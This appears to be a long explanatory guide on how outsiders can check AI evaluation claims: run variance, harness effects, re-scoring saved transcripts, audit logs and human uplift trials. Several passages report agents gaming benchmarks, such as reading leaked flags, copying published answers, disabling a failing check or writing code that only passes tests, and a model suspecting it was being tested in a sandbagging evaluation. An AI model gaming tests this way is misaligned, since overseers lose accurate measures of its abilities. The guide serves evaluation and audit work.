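Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in a smaller study, *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. They ran five of OpenAI's models five more times each on CORE-Bench, where an agent must reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. The more accurate models were more consistent. However, the models solved 93% of the tasks on average, and an agent that solves nearly everything can't vary much between runs. A checker can expect the least variation when scores are very high or very low, and the most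 when they are in the middle, such as 38%.

How much scores vary between runs also depends on the type of task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of work in business software, they varied most on complex tasks that involved several applications and least on simple operations in a single application. On an expense-reimbursement task, two models reached 0.80 in the best of their three runs, but one of them scored lower in its other two.

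### Ten attempts at a 32-step network

One of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges, takes an attacking agent 32 steps to complete. Suppose a developer reports that its model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, and a checker using the same model and set-up counts 6 successes in 10. With so few attempts, chance alone could explain the difference.

The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit an observed result, and it works better for small samples than the simple margins used for question sets. For a success rate *p* in *n* attempts, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the middle of the interval is (*p* + *z*²/(2*n*))/(1 + *z*²/*n*). It extends on each side by *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))/(1 + *z*²/*n*). For 3 successes in 10, the middle is 36% and the distance on each side is 25 points, so the interval runs from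 about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it runs from about 31% to 83%. If the true rate were 45% in both tests, the two counts would still differ by three or more about one time in four.

When a task has many steps, small changes in the success rate per step have a large effect on the completion rate. If an agent had to get all 32 steps right and each had the same chance of success, a success rate of 96.3% per step would give a completion rate of 30%, and 98.4% would give 60%. A slightly different harness might be enough to cause that two-point difference and double the completion rate. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real steps aren't equally hard and an agent can often retry a failed one.

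A checker would need about 95 attempts to estimate a success rate near 45% to within 10 points. That many attempts may be too expensive, so the checker should also look at how many of the 32 steps each attempt completed. The stopping points of ten attempts, such as steps 8, 9 and 15, give more information than a count of complete successes.

### When METR estimated the same models again

METR has done something close to a rerun of its own model scores. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR runs the model on tasks that take skilled people very different lengths of time, then fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

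In January 2026, in *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR re-estimated existing models on a revised set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon rose from 289 minutes to 320, a change well within the uncertainty of the new estimate (170 to 729 minutes). This shows that an estimate can hold up reasonably well when an evaluator replaces part of the test, although it isn't a strict rerun.

The confidence interval for a time horizon extends much further above the estimate than below it. Long tasks are expensive to build and to time with people, so a suite has few of them, and a strong model's time horizon depends heavily on those few. If only five tasks are longer than 16 hours, one lucky success raises the success rate for that group by 20 percentage points and shifts the fitted curve upward. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, its estimated time horizon is longer than any task in the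 suite, so the estimate is an extrapolation. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The choice of statistical method can also change the estimate. In March 2026, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR published a correction that lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%. Anyone comparing a new estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 with the January figure should first check that both use the corrected method.

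### Matching the budget and the harness

The UK AI Security Institute found that ten times as many tokens raised performance by up to 59%. If that is a relative increase, an agent that completed 10 steps on the small budget might complete about 16 on the large one. But a single attempt at 100 million tokens can cost as much as ten attempts at 10 million, so a checker with a fixed amount of money may have to choose between a rough score at the developer's token budget and a fairly precise score at a smaller one. To confirm the developer's figure, the checker should use the developer's token budget and report the wide margin of error.

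The checker can't run the test on a small budget and adjust the score afterwards, because extra computation doesn't always raise the score. Kapoor and colleagues found that setting a model to reason longer lowered its accuracy in most of their runs. In other set-ups, longer reasoning may raise accuracy.

Time limits are also part of the budget. Nadgir and colleagues sorted 56 failures on CORE-Bench by cause and found that the agent ran out of time in 17. In 14 of these, the agent had got stuck in a series of failed fixes. In the other three, a process in the task's environment was slow. A checker with slower machines would see more timeouts and a lower score for the same model.

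The harness can matter more than any of this. Nadgir and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on the same 39 CORE-Bench tasks in two harnesses. It solved 51% in CORE-Agent and 95% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool. The Wilson intervals are 36% to 66% and 83% to 99%, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Agent, so a harness may suit one model and hamper another. A checker who replaces the developer's harness with a respected public one may therefore get a very different score. The harness can also change the cost. Lee and Brumley paid about $51 an attempt for GPT-5.5 in their standard harness and about $10 in Codex CLI.

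On 39 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval is 87% to 99.5% for an agent that scores 97%, and 70% to 93% for one that scores 85%. These intervals overlap, so 39 tasks can't reliably separate two agents whose scores differ by 12 points.

To match the original set-up, the checker needs details that publications often omit. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for what seemed to be the same model. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still couldn't tell which report to cite. The reports had used different harnesses, and the official harness's maintainers had changed its version labels in the meantime.

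They then scored eight papers that introduce agentic benchmarks, and none stated what its runs had cost. None fully identified the software environment either. Some gave the name of a downloadable image, but a maintainer can put different contents under the same name. A digest, which is a code calculated from the contents themselves, would show whether anything had changed. A single person did the scoring, and the sample is small, but the list of what to record is useful whatever the exact figures. For the 60 software tasks, the checker should ask the developer for:

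- the exact version of the tasks, the harness and the grader
- the full system prompt and the list of tools
- the limits on steps, tokens and time
- the digest of the software environment
- the dates of the runs, which help to identify the model version
- the number of attempts and the rule for combining them into one score

### Practical limits

A checker who has all these details may still find that the test no longer runs. While Kapoor and colleagues were running their evaluations, OpenAI removed a setting from two of its models' interfaces, and several harnesses stopped working. The researchers also found providers that replaced a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, without telling users. Adding one benchmark could take a person a week before the researchers built shared software for the job. Running the tasks one after another could take weeks more, so they spread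 the work over hundreds of virtual machines.

Tasks that use live services can change even if the model and harness stay the same. Several HAL benchmarks send agents to real websites, where pages move, shops change their stock and login screens appear. Hugging Face reports environment errors in roughly 40% of HAL's runs on two benchmarks, AssistantBench and CORE-Bench. An agent's failure on a website that has changed since the developer's test is weak evidence against the original score. The checker can record which sites were reachable and, if the developer releases its results by task, exclude the tasks that no longer work from both runs.

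Some tests need expensive hardware as well as model access. In MLE-bench, agents enter 75 machine-learning competitions, each for 24 hours on one graphics processor, so a single run takes 1,800 processor-hours. RE-Bench, which METR built to test research engineering, gives an agent eight hours on each of seven tasks and up to six high-end processors at a time. An agent can train a larger model in eight hours on faster chips, so the checker needs enough of the same kind of hardware that the developer used.

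Access to a version with fewer safeguards matters even more here than for question sets, because a refusal at step 12 of a 32-step attack can end the attempt. Some models aren't available to the public in any form. Lee and Brumley could include Mythos Preview only because they had a collaboration agreement with Anthropic, and anyone checking that row of their results would need a similar agreement.

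The checker must also be able to contain the agent. An agent that is trying to break into computers needs a network with no route to real ones, and a careless setup can let it do real damage. Developers may stop testing altogether if containment is in doubt. Anthropic temporarily halted external cyber evaluations starting in July 2026 after incidents in its tests. During such a halt, a checker may be unable to rerun anything, even with the money, the tasks and the developer's goodwill.

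### Tests that happen only once

Some evaluators give an agent an entire real-world project instead of a list of tasks, such as building and publishing a phone app or investigating a research question with no published answer. The agent may work for days on a budget that would pay for a whole benchmark, and people with relevant experience then judge the result. These open-world evaluations can reveal abilities and problems that a fixed benchmark would miss, because nobody has to decide in advance what the agent should do or write a program to grade it.

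Nobody expects to repeat a long agentic task exactly. The first attempt may change the conditions for the next, because the app has already been published or the open question has already been answered. Customers, reviewers and websites respond differently on another day, and a later agent might find the first one's work online. Another attempt would be a new evaluation on a similar project, with its own judges.

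A single attempt is also very weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. The 95% Wilson interval for one success in one attempt runs from about 21% to 100%, and for one failure from 0% to about 79%. If a developer reports that its agent built a working app, a checker can confirm that the app exists and works, and can examine how much help the agent had from people. Someone would have to run the agent on more such projects to find out whether it usually succeeds.

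## Checking an agentic result from its saved records

Running the agent accounts for most of the cost of an agentic test. A checker who has the saved records of the invented developer's 60 software tasks can avoid that cost and still test most of the claim that the model finished 38% of them. The main record is the transcript, which lists every step of a run, including each tool call and its result.

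Reading a transcript uses far fewer tokens than producing it. In the software-repair attempts that Bjarnason and colleagues recorded, the model reread the whole transcript so far at each of about 31 steps and used 426,000 tokens per attempt on average. If the transcript grew evenly, it was about 27,000 tokens long by the end, so a second model could read it once using about a sixteenth of the tokens.

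In *TensorBench*, Yan and Kjolstad (2026) had two language models review the saved work of seven coding agents on 199 tasks, a total of 1,393 runs. The review cost about $650, or 47 cents a run. At that price, reviewing the 60 software tasks would cost about $28, compared with $200 to $1,900 to run them once. The models looked only at the code each agent changed and the tests it added, so reviewing full transcripts would cost more. A human specialist would cost even more, needing 30 hours to read all 60 transcripts at half an hour each.

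### Confirming that the runs are all there

The checker should first count the records. Sixty tasks with one attempt each should leave 60 records, each with an identifier, start and end times, the final state of the work and a mark. If a record is missing, the run may have crashed, or the developer may have left out a failed run. The checker should therefore ask for the harness's list of every run it started, including any that the developer stopped or repeated.

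A run can have a saved score even though the grader never ran. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found this on the HAL leaderboard, in a test where an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. The grader runs only if the agent uses a tool that closes the conversation or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. HAL's general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and quit before either happened. The grader ran in only 51% of that agent's conversations, and HAL stored the rest as failures.

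Liu graded the missing conversations from HAL's public records, without running any agent. On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, the agent's score rose from 30% to 43%, closing a 13-point gap with an agent built for this benchmark. Much of the gain came from tasks that only require looking something up, which an agent passes if it doesn't change the database. On tasks that require a change to the database, the score rose from 28% to 33%, and every newly passed conversation contained the right change. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error within five weeks. As of 3 November 2026, they had added a warning to the leaderboard but left the old scores in place.

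When evidence is missing, the checker should mark the run as unknown and can then report a range instead of a single score. In *AgentEval* (2026), researchers withheld required fields from 192 records. An ordinary checking program marked all of them as failed, while one that tested for completeness marked them as unknown. To see how the range works, suppose the developer reports 23 successes in 60 tasks, but the final state is missing for two of the successes and three of the failures. The records then support a score between 21 and 26 out of 60, or 35% to 43%.

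### Re-scoring the saved work

To re-score a software task, the checker applies the model's saved patch to a fresh copy of the original code and runs the tests. This doesn't require running a model, so the checker can do it for all 60 tasks. If the agent worked on a database, the checker starts from a clean copy, carries out the recorded tool calls in order and compares the final state with the correct one.

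Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, rechecked the saved records of 4,320 customer-service conversations and found that the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The benchmark's grader finds the correct final state by running the reference solution in the database the agent used, and it doesn't restore the database afterwards. Chen's own harness then graded each conversation a second time, so it often compared the reference solution with itself. The benchmark's own software grades only once and doesn't have this problem. Correcting the error lowered each of the four agents' scores by 24 to 34 points and moved the leader to third place.

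Chen couldn't have rerun the conversations exactly, because the provider didn't offer a fixed random seed or guarantee that the model would stay the same. Re-executing the tool calls avoided both problems. All 33,402 tool results matched the saved ones character for character, which is strong evidence that the re-execution was faithful.

Two quick tests would have caught the fault in Chen's harness, and a checker can use them on any grader. The first is to grade the same finished run twice and see whether the mark changes. The second is to grade a run in which the agent does nothing and confirm that it fails.

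The checker should start with the version of the grader that the developer used, because a newer one may apply different rules. Liu re-scored 800 saved airline conversations from another benchmark, τ²-bench, with updated grading criteria, and 77 marks changed, some up and some down. On a set of telephone-support conversations, the software did not recognise an agent's name and rebuilt the test without the customer's tools. Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the software still printed them as normal results. If the original grader reproduces the developer's marks and a newer one doesn't, the difference comes from the grader.

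People have to re-score work that no program can grade, so the checker may be able to afford only a sample. If 6 of 60 marks are wrong, a random sample of 20 will include at least one wrong mark about 92% of the time. The checker should choose the sample at random after the developer has handed over all the records.

### Reading for shortcuts and broken tasks

Re-scoring repeats the grader's judgement, so it won't catch an agent that found a way around the task. Somebody has to read the saved records to see how the agent got its result. This kind of human review roughly halved METR's estimate for GPT-5.4.

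In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published the results of a search through its past transcripts. A language model flagged suspicious runs, and people confirmed each successful case of cheating that CAISI reported. Some cases came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent must find a secret string, called a flag. CAISI had accidentally left one flag in a configuration file that agents could open. In other runs, GPT-5 and o3 looked up published solutions online and submitted the flags they found.

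CAISI also found agents that satisfied a grader without doing the job. When told to fix a bug that made a check in a program fail, o4-mini disabled the check. In a test of attacks on known software flaws, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server with a carefully built request. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader counted this as a success.

Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks. Across 498 software tasks, CAISI found five that o4-mini had passed by writing code that only satisfied the tests. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model CAISI tested on Cybench tried to guess at least one flag, but none succeeded.

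Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search HAL's logs and found agents looking up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets. The search also found benchmark tasks among the worked examples in one agent set-up for the airline test, a leak that the accuracy score alone would not have revealed. The team had already paid for the runs, but removed that set-up from its analysis.

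Transcripts can also show that a task is broken. If an agent fails because a file is missing or an instruction contradicts the grader, the failure is weak evidence about the model's ability. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures into real failures, grading errors, broken tasks and runs with too little evidence to judge. Because the sample included no successes, the audit couldn't estimate how often agents passed by mistake. A checker who suspects that a score is too high should read the successes first. But when a developer reports that its model lacks a dangerous ability, the checker should start with the failures, because the developer has more reason to understate the score.

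Some problems appear only in the model's reasoning, which developers often leave out of shared transcripts. OpenAI describes a test by Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models. The test gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that a high score might lead its developer to block its release or remove the tested ability. GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly on two versions of the test, which suggests that it wasn't underperforming on purpose. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected it was being tested in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples. OpenAI has given Apollo and METR access to such reasoning since GPT-5, and anyone checking a hidden-ability claim should ask for the same access.

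### What automated reviewers miss

Language models make it affordable to review thousands of runs, but they miss a lot. The best recent measurements come from checking tasks rather than runs. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models the instructions, reference solutions and grading code for 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Of the 24 defects that human experts had already found, the best single model identified 13, and the five models together identified 20. The whole review cost $14.38.

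Seeing the agents' work doesn't reliably help models find defects. On ScienceAgentBench, the best model found 11 of 12 known defects when it could also see the agents' programs and results, up from 10 without them. On BIXBench, the effect was mixed across models.

Many of the models' 383 findings on the 50 BIXBench tasks matched none of the experts' findings. Tu and colleagues sorted through the unmatched ones in under an hour and kept 24 as strong candidates, which described five separate problems. Some were real issues that the experts had missed. For example, all five models noticed that one reference solution silently dropped two samples.

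Harmful side effects are especially hard for automated reviewers to detect. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) tested older models as judges of web agents. In one set of runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified 87.5% of the successful runs, and 87.5% of the runs it called successful were successful. It found a third of the cases with side effects, such as an agent changing something it shouldn't have touched, and only 7% of the cases it flagged were real. These percentages are rough because they could come from as few as eight successes and three side effects.

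An AI reviewer may also be judging its own work. Yan and Kjolstad used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as reviewers, and needed a special rule because both models were also among the agents under review. The reviewers looked for four kinds of gaming, such as empty patches and added tests that would pass whatever the code did. They flagged 17% of the judged runs by an agent using the openly available model Qwen3, 5.4% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 1.5% or less for each of the other five agents. The reviewers didn't judge whether the code worked, so a low rate is no evidence that the patches were correct.

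The checker can estimate how much cheating an automated reviewer has missed by having a person read a random sample of the runs the reviewer didn't flag. If 60 such runs contain no cheating, the true rate among unflagged runs is probably below 5%. The checker can also plant a few known cheats among the transcripts and count how many the reviewer catches.

### Recomputing the headline figure

After the checker has reviewed the marks, the score depends on how successes that came from cheating are counted. For example, the review might find that 5 of the developer's 23 successes were shortcuts.

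| Treatment of the 5 shortcuts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 23 of 60 | 38% |
| Leave those runs out | 18 of 55 | 33% |
| Count them as failures | 18 of 60 | 30% |

Counting shortcuts as failures assumes the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, while leaving those tasks out assumes it would have done about as well on them as on the rest. The checker can't tell from the records which assumption is right, so they should report all three figures unless the developer set a rule before the test.

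For time horizons, which depend on a few very long tasks, the choice can matter far more. METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. METR considers its estimates unreliable above 16 hours, and the two higher figures exceed that limit. Anyone quoting a single figure for this model should say which counting rule produced it.

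A developer's cost figures also need recomputing. HAL's software logged some model calls in both an outer and an inner layer, then added the two. Liu found exactly double the real token count in 70 of 134 runs. The leaderboard listed one Claude Opus 4.1 run at $149.98 when it had cost $74.99. HAL has acknowledged the error but had not recalculated the costs by 3 November 2026, so a checker who budgets a rerun from its published costs may set aside up to twice what is needed.

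### Records too thin to check

These checks work only if the developer saved the right records. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of detecting agent failures, treats the saved record as a limit on what any audit can do. For instance, a method that reads only an agent's declared configuration can't be used in a test that uses finished transcripts.

Chen tried to apply the same grader tests to a second, independently built benchmark but couldn't. An outsider can't rebuild the correct final state from that benchmark's log of tool calls, because the software creates that state only while a test is running. Of the 21 tasks Chen hoped to use, three looked usable but turned out to be false positives. Other researchers have compared the benchmark's stored records with its scores, so a checker may be able to confirm that a score fits the record and still be unable to test the grader.

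Records can also include actions the agent didn't take. HAL's grader carried out the correct solution in the same environment as the agent, and HAL saved both sets of actions in one list. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of those records, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed the complete correct solution. On tasks where the correct solution had at least two steps, removing the grader's actions before re-executing the rest raised agreement with the recorded marks from 70% to 92%.

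The table lists what the checker needs for each job. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) recommends much of it, including file reads, searches and the grader's messages.

| Job | Records to request |
|---|---|
| Confirm that the set is complete | Every run started, with identifiers, times and reasons for stopping |
| Re-score | The final patch or files, the starting environment, all tool calls with their arguments, and the grader's exact version |
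| Look for shortcuts | Full transcripts with tool results, files opened, searches and, where possible, the model's reasoning |
| Look for broken tasks | Task instructions, the reference solution and the grader's messages |
| Recompute the score and cost | The mark for every attempt, the rule for combining attempts, and token use for each model call |

Every entry should also show whether the agent, the simulated user, the harness or the grader wrote it.

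### Results that prove themselves

Some outputs are themselves strong evidence of success. In a hacking challenge, an agent that submits the right flag has normally broken in, because the flag is too long to guess. A checker can run the tests on a software patch to see whether it passes. A machine-checked mathematical proof is written in a formal language, so a small program can verify every step.

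Checking an agentic result can cost a tiny fraction of what it cost to produce. Finding solutions to problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, which are associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, cost more than $220,000 in compute, but someone who receives a solution can check it without repeating the search.

An agent can submit a correct flag or a patch that passes the tests without having solved the task. CAISI's transcripts include flags that agents found online and patches that passed without fixing the fault. An evaluator can keep agents from finding flags online by generating a new random flag for every attempt, but this doesn't help if the agent can open a file containing the flag. More thorough tests, ideally ones the agent never sees, let fewer faulty patches pass. A machine-checked proof leaves much less room for error, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the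 formal statement means the same as the original problem and that the proof adds no unproved assumptions.

Even a correct proof doesn't show who or what found it. A person might have supplied the main idea, or the model might have succeeded once in a thousand attempts, so the checker still needs the transcripts to confirm a claim about the model's ability or success rate. When a developer reports a failure, such as a model being unable to break into a network, no output can prove that the model lacked the ability. The checker has to examine whether the developer gave the model enough time, money and suitable tools.

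### Testing whether the transcripts are real

So far the checker has assumed that the transcripts are authentic. A developer could have edited them, or run a stronger or weaker model than the one it named. The checker can test for this in three technical ways.

The most practical is to recompute a random sample of the model's outputs:

1. The developer hands over the transcripts with the exact text the model saw at each step, the sampling settings and the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices.
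2. The checker picks some steps at random and gives the recorded text to a trusted copy of the model.
3. That copy predicts the next token at each point, using the same seed, and the checker compares its choices with the tokens in the transcript.
4. The checker counts the mismatches. Rounding differences cause a few in honest transcripts, but a different model or an edited passage should cause many more.

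If somebody altered 10 of 1,000 steps, recomputing 300 random steps would cover at least one altered step about 97% of the time. If they altered only one, the chance would be 30%.

*DiFR* (2025), a method of this kind, handles the rounding problem by measuring how much the recorded tokens differ from those a trusted copy of the model produces with the same seed. With 300 tokens of output, it could distinguish a model from a version stored at much lower precision (4 bits) almost perfectly. The provider does no extra computing, since the tokens themselves are the evidence. However, the checker needs a trusted copy of the model, which developers of closed models won't usually hand over, and the provider must have recorded the seeds.

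Tool results make up much of an agentic transcript, and recomputing the model's outputs doesn't show that the tool results are genuine. The checker can re-run the recorded commands in a fresh environment and compare the results, as Chen did. That works for a sealed test environment but not for a website that has since changed.

The second method is to run the test inside tamper-evident hardware, often called a trusted execution environment, where a chip runs a program in an area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. First the developer and the checker agree on the test software, and each computes its digest. The developer then loads the model in encrypted form. The chip calculates the digest of what it is running and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. After the test, the checker verifies the signature and compares the digests, which confirms that the agreed software and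 model produced the result.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) built a prototype that ran benchmarks this way on Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta. The developer and evaluator didn't have to reveal the model or the questions to each other, which would help with the private and hazardous question sets that outsiders can't otherwise rerun. But somebody has to set up the hardware before the test, so this method can't authenticate old transcripts. The checker must also trust the chip's manufacturer and its defences against attack. If the agreed grader is faulty, the chip will certify the faulty score. The chip also can't verify information that an agent gets from outside websites or servers.

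The third method is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model. The developer publishes a digest of the model, then generates a proof for each output, which the checker verifies against the digest. The checker doesn't need to trust the hardware or have a copy of the model, but generating the proofs takes a great deal of computation. *zkLLM* (2024) needed just under 15 minutes to produce a proof for one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Frontier models are much larger, and agentic attempts run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so proving a whole benchmark at that speed isn't practical. At best, a checker might ask for proofs of a few randomly chosen steps.

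### When the developer chooses what to show

A developer can mislead a checker with authentic transcripts by handing over only its best run. Suppose its model would finish 33% of the 60 tasks on average, and the developer runs the whole set five times. With the standard deviation of about 4.3 points estimated earlier for a set this size, the best of the five runs will score about 38% on average, and it will pass every test described so far.

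The usual safeguard is to commit to the log in advance. Before the test, the developer gives the checker its list of tasks, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the rule for repeating crashed runs. During the test, the harness adds a digest of the previous entry to each log entry, so changing an old entry alters every later digest. The developer sends the latest digest to the checker at regular intervals. If it later hands over an edited log, the digests won't match the ones it sent.

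The checker must hold these digests, because a developer that controls the whole log could delete the bad runs, recalculate the digests and sign the shorter version. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) separates the integrity of a log from its completeness for this reason. It proposes testing audit methods on trimmed and re-signed logs but doesn't run that test.

A developer can still leave runs out of a committed log. It could rehearse the test in private and start the official log only once it was satisfied with the results, or run several copies and commit to only one. To make this harder, the checker can supply a fresh random seed for each attempt just before it starts, and count any seed without a finished transcript as a failure unless the crash rule covers it. The developer then can't pass off a rehearsal as the official run, though it can still use rehearsals to tune the harness.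 The checker can also compare the log with independent records, such as the bill from an outside model provider. If the developer tests its own model on its own computers, there is no such bill, so the checker would need access to its internal usage records or someone present during the test.

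## Why a human uplift trial cannot simply be run again

To test the invented developer's claim that its model helped volunteers write better laboratory plans, a checker must repeat the trial with new people. The original 80 volunteers can't take part again because they learned from the first trial. If the second result differs from the first, the cause may be the people, the model or chance, and a trial of the usual size often can't show which.

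### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the research non-profit Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind with beginners in a physical laboratory. The trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI models help beginners carry out the laboratory steps involved in building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

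The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area through universities, social media and recruitment sites, and paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. Participants could have at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and about four in five were undergraduates. They all took a four-hour course on using AI models before learning which group they were in.

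An independent statistician then assigned 77 people at random to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group. The AI group could use the ordinary internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The other group worked on laptops that blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries on search pages. Neither group could ask for help by email or chat, and the groups worked in separate spaces.

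From 26 June to 22 August, each participant had 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) to attempt five tasks. The first was accurate pipetting. The next three formed the core sequence: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The last was measuring an amount of RNA. The researchers set a goal for each task but gave no instructions. Participants had to work out a method and choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items, and they could try as often as they liked.

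The staff who measured the results didn't know who had used which tools. Two couriers collected the samples under coded identities, and the researchers mixed samples from both groups before testing them. Participants knew their own group because they could tell whether they were using a chatbot.

The main comparison, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. On the second day, they lowered the pipetting standard for moving on to the next tasks because few people had met it. After the trial, but before they knew who was in which group, they cut the threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level. A team that repeats the trial has to use the amended rules, or its success rates won't be comparable.

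### Four people against five

Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 in the internet-only group. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI cutting a beginner's chance of success to about a quarter of what it would be with the internet alone, or multiplying it by 2.6.

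The individual tasks looked better for AI, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's own summary.

| Task | AI group | Internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

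Only the cell-culture gap came close to statistical significance. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would turn up about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (80% against 63%) and passed the usual threshold. That comparison is weaker evidence, because people chose whether to keep coming, and the tools they had may have affected that choice.

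Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It estimates that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this model after seeing the completion rates, so the 1.4 is a suggestion for the next trial to test, not this trial's main finding.

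The main result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the AI group. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

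### How many people a repeat would need

Active Site says that one or two lucky participants can change the main result. If AI made no difference and everyone had a 6% chance of completing the sequence, then in repeats of the same size the AI group would come out ahead about 43% of the time, the internet-only group equally often, and the rest would be ties. A checker who repeated the trial and saw six people complete the sequence in the AI group and four in the internet-only group wouldn't have contradicted Hong and colleagues.

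The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)², where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375/0.0025, or about 430 people per group. Exact tests suit such small counts better but need somewhat more people.

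| Internet only | With AI | Why this pair is of interest | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | A fivefold gain, which Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine | 50 |
| 6.6% | 21.6% | A gain of 15 percentage points | 80 |
| 55% | 69% | Cell culture, as Hong and colleagues observed it | 200 |
| 5% | 10% | A doubling | 430 |
| 6.6% | 11% | The median forecast for the AI group in 2030 | 650 |

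A repeat trial of the same size would probably detect a very large effect but could easily miss a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues chose their sample size because their pilot work suggested success rates of about 19% and 40%, which 75 people per group would have been enough to tell apart. But the tasks turned out to be much harder for beginners than they had expected.

After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial. If they were right and the internet-only rate stayed at 6.6%, a trial would need about 62,000 people per group to detect the difference.

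The number of participants needed also depends on the statistical test. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement and needs about 340 people per group to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. But AI can also make people worse at a task, which such a test cannot detect. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a 0.5% risk of a false alarm for new causal claims, instead of 5%. With a two-sided test, which looks for changes in either direction, that stricter threshold raises the requirement to about 730 per group, or nearly 1,500 people in total.

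The original trial cost $1.9 million and took four people's full attention for over a year, according to a researcher who helped run it (METR, 2026). That is roughly 40,000 times the cost of rerunning the invented developer's biology questions, which would be about $48. A trial with 860 people would need about 134,000 hours of supervised laboratory time, compared with about 24,000 for the original. Scaling the whole budget in proportion gives $10.7 million, though the actual cost should be lower because most of the costs are fixed. METR considers the shortage of people who can run such a trial a bigger obstacle than the money.

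Timing is a problem even for a checker with the money and the staff. METR notes that developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Recruitment, ethics approval and eight weeks in the laboratory take longer than that, so an outside checker will normally finish repeating the trial after the model has been released.

The invented developer's trial is cheaper to repeat, because its volunteers only wrote plans and the graders could score each plan, which gives more information than a pass or fail. Even so, a trial with 40 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.63 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of the scores is 15 points out of 100, that is a gap of more than 9 points.

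If the developer's trial only just reached statistical significance and its estimate of the effect was exactly right, a repeat of the same size would reach significance only about half the time. A checker who gets a non-significant result should therefore compare the two estimates and their margins of error, because comparing only whether each result was significant will make many honest trials look like failures.

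### Why the conditions don't come back

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift trials. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. One expert explained why reviewers can't simply ask for the same trial on another model: "It's not a static benchmark that you can just re-run."

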